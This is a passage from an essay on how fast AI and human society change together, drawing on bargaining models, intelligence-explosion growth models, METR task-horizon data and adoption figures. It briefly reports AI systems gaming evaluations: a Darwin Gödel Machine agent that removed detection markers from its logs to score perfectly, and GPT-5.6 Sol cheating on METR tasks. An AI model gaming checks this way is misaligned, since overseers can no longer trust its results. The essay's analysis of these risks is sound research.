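The model also underestimates how quickly people can respond. It represents them mainly by their numbers, which change once per human generation, and their accuracy, which is either fixed or changes through inheritance. It leaves out faster cultural responses, such as customers abandoning a faulty chatbot within days. If people could improve their accuracy or rewards within one AI generation, the ratio of 25 to 120 would matter much less.

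In another respect, counting people is too optimistic, because a growing population could still lose its income, its skills and any say in how it lives.

### Other models of dependence

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, gives institutions a larger role. In this model, people and AI benefit each other, conflict harms both, and governance limits conflict. A simulated society with moderate governance scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence. Without governance, AI came to dominate and the score was 0.320. Too much governance prevented useful AI development, and the score was 0.352.

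Chakraborty also varied how developed AI and governance were at the start. Of 1,225 combinations, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, since they kept the starting point fixed and varied the failures. AI's initial level of development mattered most in Chakraborty's simulations. If AI was moderately developed, most levels of early governance led to coexistence, but if it was far ahead, it usually dominated.

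This only weakly supports the idea that a large early lead is hard to undo. Chakraborty's equations already assume that governance reduces conflict, so the simulations could not have shown otherwise. Chakraborty also proves that society will settle into a single stable state if restraining forces are strong enough, but the proof does not cover these simulations, which end in three different states.

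More importantly, Chakraborty's AI lineages do not compete. The model takes the benefit AI brings to people as given and cannot show whether a selfish lineage would spread among helpful ones, which is the problem Hendrycks raised and Lo and Zhao analysed. Hendrycks's argument needs qualifying, because selfishness wins only if people fail to reward help accurately enough. But Lo and Zhao agree with him that people lose influence once AI no longer needs what they offer.

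Mohseni reaches the same conclusion by using a bargaining model to examine whether people are better off than they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's calculations, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up that fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. If the AI could keep 90% of its output on its own, no such bargain would be possible.

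How capable AI is has no direct effect on whether its dependence on people keeps it beneficial. A more capable AI gains more from working with people, but it can also produce more without them, and the two effects cancel out. The outcome depends instead on how much of its output AI would lose without people, much as Lo and Zhao's formula depends on the ratio of AI's restoration capacity to people's. Mohseni treats the ability to act quickly as one source of bargaining power, which can give AI a larger share of the gains. People may therefore end up worse off than before even while AI still needs them.

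Mohseni accepts that an AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone if it can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. But AI could leave people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A much richer world would not give an indifferent AI a reason to share, even if people had become cheap to support.

Mohseni also considers which people AI needs. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, and none of them gains much from AI's dependence. A group that alone controls something essential, such as advanced chips, is in a much stronger position. In one example, such a group stays better off than before AI until AI is almost independent. Everyone else needs AI to care about them much earlier, and their fate may depend on how the controlling group treats them.

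## How does I. J. Good's intelligence explosion bear on the question?

An AI generation now lasts three months to a year. People spend much of that time choosing what to build, planning experiments, arguing about the results and approving the release. I. J. Good's 1965 argument is about what happens when machines do this work instead.

### What Good argued

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

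People who quote Good's argument often leave out his condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd thing to rely on, because the machine itself would have to supply the method of control. Earlier, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

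Good thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together, a relationship that others called "symbiotic" and he preferred to call "biomechanical". Like Licklider, he assigned routine calculation to the machine and imagination to the person. But he noticed that much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master, so a machine could take over a good deal of that too. He also expected the feats of such teams, by 1980 or so, to attract large grants for further development, so the partnership would help fund the ultraintelligent machine that would make it unnecessary.

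Good thought all this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The word "unquestionably" is a more serious problem, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third and so on, no machine in the series will be even 22% better than the first.

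The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer's ability to create intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's own intelligence. His evidence was Alan Turing. On Chalmers's account, Turing differed fairly little from an average person in design ability, yet he helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing of the kind. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this unconvincing because one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, can't show that the thesis will hold through many rounds of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

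In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the gap as a question about investment, for which economists have a model. A system that becomes more intelligent can use the gain to become more intelligent still, so the outcome depends on the return it gets each time.

### Research that no longer waits for people

Let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let L be the amount of research work going on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a standard model of innovation, which in simplified notation is

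growth rate of A = d × L<sup>a</sup> / A<sup>b</sup>

where d is a constant. The return to research effort, a, is at most 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, b, measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers there are. If their number stays the same, growth slows as the easy ideas run out, and companies can keep up the pace only by hiring. But once AI does all the research, L equals C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. The growth rate then becomes

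growth rate of A = d × C<sup>a</sup> × A<sup>a − b</sup>

Each improvement still makes the next one harder to find, but it now also enlarges the research workforce. Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller.

With a − b = 0.2, A has to grow 32-fold for the growth rate to double, because 32 to the power of 0.2 is 2. That sounds mild, but the effect accumulates. Suppose that A is growing at first at a rate that would double it every year:

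| a − b | First 32-fold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 7.2 years | 14.4 years | 28.9 years |

In the top row, each 32-fold gain takes half as long as the one before, so in the model A becomes infinite after about 7.2 years. Probably nobody who works on these models believes this will literally happen. They expect the model to stop fitting before then, perhaps after A has increased a great deal.

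Good's argument bears on coevolution because the number of human researchers appears in the first equation but not in the second. As long as people do the research, the speed of AI is loosely tied to theirs. Once they don't, the ratio between the two speeds has no obvious ceiling, and any limit has to come from chips, experiments or the supply of ideas. Taking people out of the research also removes a source of hope in the lag model, which was that AI's demands might be able to grow only as fast as people adapted to them.

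*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, meaning ever more research labour from the same chips, but does not directly describe intelligence. The paper suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time.

### Estimates of the returns

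Researchers often report the two exponents as a ratio, a/b, and progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Growth accelerates at very different rates across this range. If a is 1, its highest possible value, a ratio of 1.2 means that the growth rate doubles each time A grows 64-fold. At a ratio of 1.9, it doubles each time A grows a little more than fourfold.

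Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the feedback loop with computing power held constant. When AI first takes over the research, software progress jumps to about eight times its 2020–2024 pace, give or take a factor of four. After that, the loop either accelerates or fades. Plausible ratios run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the estimated chance of acceleration is about 60%. People would have to cope with the initial jump even if the loop then faded.

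Computing power may limit AI research more tightly than ideas do, because research requires experiments and experiments need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that software improvements alone can cause an explosion only if extra thinking can readily substitute for extra computing power. If a laboratory had enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, ten thousand AI researchers could choose those experiments much more carefully than ten people could, and learn more from each. But they could still run only 100 a week, and beyond some point choosing more carefully would add very little.

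Much depends on how large the experiments have to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they do. If researchers can keep learning what they need from small models, the shortage of chips matters much less. AI could also do research on chips, and the same overview cites a model in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if AI automates both hardware and software research fast enough.

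According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Researchers would struggle to find such changes through small experiments and would need large amounts of computing power. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most software progress. But it argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion look more likely.

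These disagreements are mostly about whether progress would keep accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that sceptics of an explosion also expect AI to speed up AI research, but think something will stop the speed-up from becoming self-reinforcing.

### How long each round takes

In the equations, A rises smoothly, as if every small improvement took effect at once. In reality, someone has to train a new model or build a new chip before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that if it never falls below some minimum, A cannot become infinite by a definite date, however large the improvements are. That can happen only if the generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

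Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. In his example, computing speed has been doubling every two years when AIs take over the work of improving it. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

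A very fast intelligence explosion couldn't go on for long, because factories can't build new chips in an afternoon. According to the paper, a round of improvement can take decades for a new method of making chips, months for the main stage of training a language model, or seconds for the software that surrounds a model and tells it how to proceed. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, so they would probably soon stop producing improvements unless the slower rounds continued too.

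In one plausible course of events, according to the paper, human-led research first grows exponentially at a steady rate. As AI takes over, the rounds shorten and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until A approaches some limit and levels off. That limit could be far below the best intelligence that physics allows. For example, progress could stall for lack of training data on subjects that people have never written down.

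For people trying to keep up, it makes little difference whether the curve is heading for infinity or is just very steep. According to the paper, even if AI research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the last century compressed at the same rate.

Self-improvement may also make the jumps between releases larger, which would leave people fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Suppose an AI with a thousand times today's capability would be dangerous without new laws. If capability doubles with each release, people see about nine intermediate versions before that point, compared with one if it grows 32-fold.

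An intelligence explosion would be enough for AI to outpace people, but AI could also outpace them without one. American legislatures fell 40 years or more behind the railways, even though people designed every new locomotive.

### Fast search and wrong targets

In 1991 Farmer and Belin anticipated that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. According to Lo and Zhao, Farmer and Belin's essay predicted that evolution would then run far faster than it does in biology. Artificial organisms would pass on what they acquired during their lives, and new features would come from design instead of random variation.

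Lo and Zhao quantify this idea by giving three populations the same problem. The environment rewards a certain action 40% of the time at first, then 60% of the time permanently. One individual in 10,000 already behaves ideally for the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the way that suited the old ones. The change reduces each population's growth, and Lo and Zhao count the generations it takes to remove 99% of that loss.

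| How the population improves | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Better-adapted individuals have more descendants | 145 |
| Inherited learning | Individuals also close 10% of the remaining gap and pass this on | 22 |
| Self-directed search | Before learning, they also try out a variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

Human genes would take about 4,000 years to go through 145 generations, while AI would take between a year and a half and about six years to go through 6.2. But comparing AI with genes again overstates AI's advantage. Compared with human culture, AI's main advantages are shorter rounds and the number of variants it can test.

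AI can test a lot of ideas. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents tried different approaches and shared their intermediate findings. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a computer could check.

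In the model, though, extra variants soon add little. With five per generation instead of one, the population needs 4.1 generations, and with 20 it still needs about 3.7. No variant can close more than half of the gap, so even with unlimited variants the population would need at least three generations. Only shorter generations could speed it up beyond that limit.

Weak learning can also slow adaptation. If individuals close only 1% of the gap in each generation, the learning population needs 223 generations, more than it would have needed without learning. Weak learning makes poorly adapted individuals slightly better, which reduces the advantage that would have let the ideal ones replace them.

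None of this is an intelligence explosion, because the individuals in the model never get better at searching. Lo and Zhao say that adaptation could accelerate further if improvements also made the search better. Their most useful result for coevolution is that the direction of the search depends on who or what judges the variants.

Suppose the environment rewards the action 60% of the time, but the test used to select variants favours behaviour suited to 80%. Starting from 40%, the lineage improves until it reaches 60%. It then continues towards 80%, doing worse in reality while its test scores keep rising. Testing more variants only gets it to 80% sooner. At 80% it loses about 0.105 in growth per generation on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.081 at 40%.

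This has already happened on a small scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. Its developers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools, and they detected such claims with special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the few individuals that were right from the start have more descendants. The correction takes longest when the target is only slightly wrong, because those individuals then have only slightly more descendants than the rest. It works only because some individuals were never trained towards the wrong target. If one company's test shapes every copy of a model, there may be no such individuals.

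After people had stopped doing the research, they could still influence AI, for example by setting the target. They would need to notice a wrong target and replace it before the search had gone too far. At three months per generation, a search like the one in the model would be nearly finished in 18 months, before the education ministry in the earlier example had published its rules.

### Will ideas run out first?

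Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow and gullible fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one.

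People have wrongly assumed before that rapid growth would continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which is what b measures, so diminishing returns alone don't settle whether Good's loop fades. In one of Thorstad's own examples, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies added more researchers and spent more money. Thorstad says this can't continue, and he is surely right about human researchers. In Good's loop, though, the improvements supply the additional researchers, so the loop fades only if ideas get harder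 to find faster than the workforce grows.

Thorstad is more convincing about the limits of the evidence. His complaint that Chalmers relied on a single moment in history also applies, to a lesser degree, to the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which come from a period when people did the research and AI was much less capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about the evidence, though it takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. Measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later.

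But AI doesn't need to improve by many orders of magnitude to outpace people. Thorstad argues against the prediction that machines will exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice, but he allows that falling research productivity may not be a great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Even an advance of that size could be more than a legislature or a school system can adapt to in a few years.

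Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has the same weakness. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That is a good reason to expect no explosion, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a tenfold speed-up as dangerous.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Chess ratings, for instance, have risen linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone believes they did.

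The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in points is exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad's challenge therefore still applies in another form. Anyone who predicts that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent should be able to say what that means, and so far the models mostly measure something else, such as efficiency.

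### An explosion with people inside it

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but no individual designed modern AI. It took researchers, chipmakers, programmers, power station builders and the millions of people who wrote the text that models learn from. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations more than to single brains, so a machine with a better brain would not set off an explosion by itself. In 2026 James Evans, an organiser of the Santa Fe meeting on symbiogenesis, took up a related idea with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, with people and many AI agents working together.

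If this is right, Good reached his conclusion too quickly. A machine could be better than every engineer at every task and still be worse at producing AI than the whole industry, just as the best footballer in the world would lose to an average team. Improvement would then have to happen across the whole society, including its people. The gap in speed between people and AI would be smaller because the rest of society would keep slowing AI down.

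However, a society need not include people. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem divided up the work and built on each other's results, much as a scientific community does. They relied on mathematics that people had written down over centuries, but for those 88 hours the community was made up of AI agents. Good anticipated this in 1962, when he imagined machines organised in a hierarchy and remarked that if they communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

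Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks shows that AI's pace stays tied to people's for as long as they do some of the work of AI research. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the research as a whole can become at most ten times faster. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

It also makes keeping them a competitive disadvantage. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and became a hundred times faster at it, a company would spend more than 90% of each project waiting for the people who do the rest. It would finish only about nine times faster than before AI took over any of the work, while a competitor that managed without them could finish almost a hundred times faster.

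## How fast are AI and human society changing now?

People still do much of the research at AI companies, so the loop that Good described has not closed. AI is nevertheless improving quickly, though estimates of how quickly depend heavily on what researchers measure. The same is true of estimates of how quickly society is changing. OpenAI gained more than a billion weekly users in under four years, but three-quarters of American businesses still do not use AI.

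### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to an AI system, whose chance of success usually falls as the tasks get longer, and fits a curve to the results. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people. The AI system typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

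The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and the doubling time has since shortened. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the period after 2023 as about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months.

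The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR often has to estimate how long tasks would take people, and in the January 2026 version of its test, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, correcting the error would shrink every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with task length could change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its ablest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

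Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated. Metavert reports that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for most work. The horizon at an 80% success rate is four to ten times shorter. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had a horizon of about 17 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%.

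Finally, the tenfold yearly growth applies to work that a computer can check. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR added to test judgement instead. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier METR had placed every model clearly below it. METR still has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

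Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration may not be general, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measures showing a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check.

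### Full marks on a test, and failure at the office

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

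GPT-6.2 Astra is certainly far better at such games than the models of March, but the rise from almost nothing to full marks in eight months doesn't measure how fast ability grew. When the items in a test are about equally hard, a moderate gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. In the same way, if all the shelves in a kitchen are at about the same height, a child who grows five centimetres may go from reaching none of them to reaching them all. Once a model has full marks, the test can't measure any further gain. The difference of almost 30 points between the two setups also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

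Epoch AI got a very different result in the same month when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

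Saturated tests can exaggerate progress, but a pass mark can also hide it. A model that improved from 30% to 82% against Epoch's standard would have failed every task both before and after the improvement. Epoch is also a small organisation with particular tastes in research. Still, its result is a good reason not to treat a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AI can replace a researcher.

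Records from inside AI companies fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 23% of delegated research tasks without human intervention in March 2026, and 46% by October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

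The investor and author Ramez Naam used these records to estimate how long a real task can be before agents fail more than a fifth of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that predictions based on the same models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

Naam concludes that the influential charts are badly misleading. They do mislead anyone who reads them as a forecast of office work, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear criterion for success. A real request may depend on a conversation from last week, and some requests may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Agents with a horizon of 16 minutes can still be useful on longer tasks. OpenAI's agents finished nearly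 half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which saves a lot of time if the results are quick to check.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

In the measurement closest to Good's argument, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures that AI companies should publish. The Rundown AI explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

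Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which might be too generous. The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. A company could hand all its research to AI and progress no faster if the AI worked at the same speed as the people it replaced.

From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. It found that AI scores on well-specified tasks were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia's summary, METR would not be surprised if the true figure for progress on such tasks were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers. AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

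These conclusions are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. There was also no control group, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

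A doubling of progress is much less than the agents' activity would suggest. At OpenAI, an average researcher's agents now run for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, 11 times as much as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, since AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and decide which systems to release.

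### Users, businesses and laws

On the human side, the number of AI users is changing fastest. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023 and about 800 million in October 2025, so the total grew by roughly half in the past year. But this count doesn't measure how much each person uses AI, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

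Businesses are changing more slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it is over 60%. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher than before. The effect may have grown within those companies, since this figure doesn't measure its size. Even so, if AI were transforming most businesses, more of them would presumably be reporting an effect on profit by now.

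Electricity also spread slowly at first. Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They did not reach half until around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the decade after that.

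The delay came from the need to redesign factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, which drove every machine through belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger benefit came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines over a single floor, in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to plan them.

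A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every procedure unchanged may be at the same stage as early electrified factories that replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old layout. AI should spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring in the customer's building and can help redesign the work. Some delay will probably remain, because someone has to decide who is responsible when the new procedure goes wrong.

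Laws take years as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, about 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans, such as the one on using AI to score people's social behaviour, applied from February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026, five years and three months after it proposed the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of more than a year to the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

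Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI can finish would double nine times in five years and three months, making it about 500 times longer. The original proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during the negotiations, partly because of ChatGPT. The Act therefore did better than the education ministry in the earlier example.

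### Words that people picked up from chatbots

Some parts of culture have responded to AI much sooner. Chatbots overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve", and two studies have looked for those words in human speech.

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues had ChatGPT edit a large collection of emails, essays, articles and papers to see which words it kept adding. They then searched for those words in about 740,000 hours of recordings from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. Speakers' use of several of these words, including "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

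Some of the speakers may have been reading aloud text written by ChatGPT, in which case the change would be in how people prepare talks, not in how they speak. That explanation is less plausible for casual conversation. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek analyzed 22.1 million words of only unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate but significant rise in words associated with AI after 2022, and no consistent change in synonyms of those words. They leave open whether AI caused the rise, because language also changes by itself and chatbots may have picked up words that were already becoming fashionable.

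Together, the studies make it likely that chatbots changed how some people talk within about two years. Both looked mostly at people who talk about academic subjects or technology, and these people probably use chatbots more than most. Borrowing a few words is also a much shallower change than adopting a new belief about how to bring up children. The studies cover only half of a coevolutionary loop, because they don't show whether the changes in people's speech affected later models.

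Researchers have better tools for tracking such changes than before, but those tools are now part of what they are tracking. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews methods that represent each word or idea as a point in a space with many dimensions, where those that people use in similar ways are close together. Researchers can then watch the points move as a culture changes. They have used such maps to predict which scientific discoveries two teams will make independently at nearly the same time, a pattern that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas studied in 1922. Another team trained a language model on text from one period and used it to forecast what political partisans would argue in later crises.

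Guilbeault and colleagues call AI a mirror of culture when it measures culture, and an engine of culture when it writes, recommends and talks. Because the same systems do both, they propose an "uncertainty principle", by analogy with Heisenberg's, which holds that the more precisely AI can describe where a culture is now, the less reliably it can forecast where the culture will go. For example, a model trained on everything written up to November 2022 would have had exact data on how common the word "delve" was, but nothing to show how often people would say it in 2024, after hundreds of millions of them had started talking to chatbots.

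The physics is only an analogy. Heisenberg's limit holds however good the instruments are, but a forecaster who knew what AI companies were about to release, and how people would use it, could allow for at least some of the effect. The principle still makes it harder to measure how fast culture is changing, because forecasts may get worse either when change speeds up or when culture changes in ways that the old data did not contain.

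### Does slow adoption let society set the pace?

The slow adoption figures for businesses would matter most if AI could affect society only as fast as society adopted it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing products, getting people and firms to use those products, and reorganising work in ways that make them profitable to use. They think AI's economic effects depend on the later stages, which move at the speed of people and institutions and are likely to take decades.

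Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why AI spreads slowly. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, users rightly insist on evidence, which takes time to collect. One company's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had performed well in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Developers often can't find such faults in a laboratory, so they have to release a product cautiously, learn from its failures and then release it a little more widely. Self-driving cars have spread this way. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, whose benefits came only after owners redesigned their factories.

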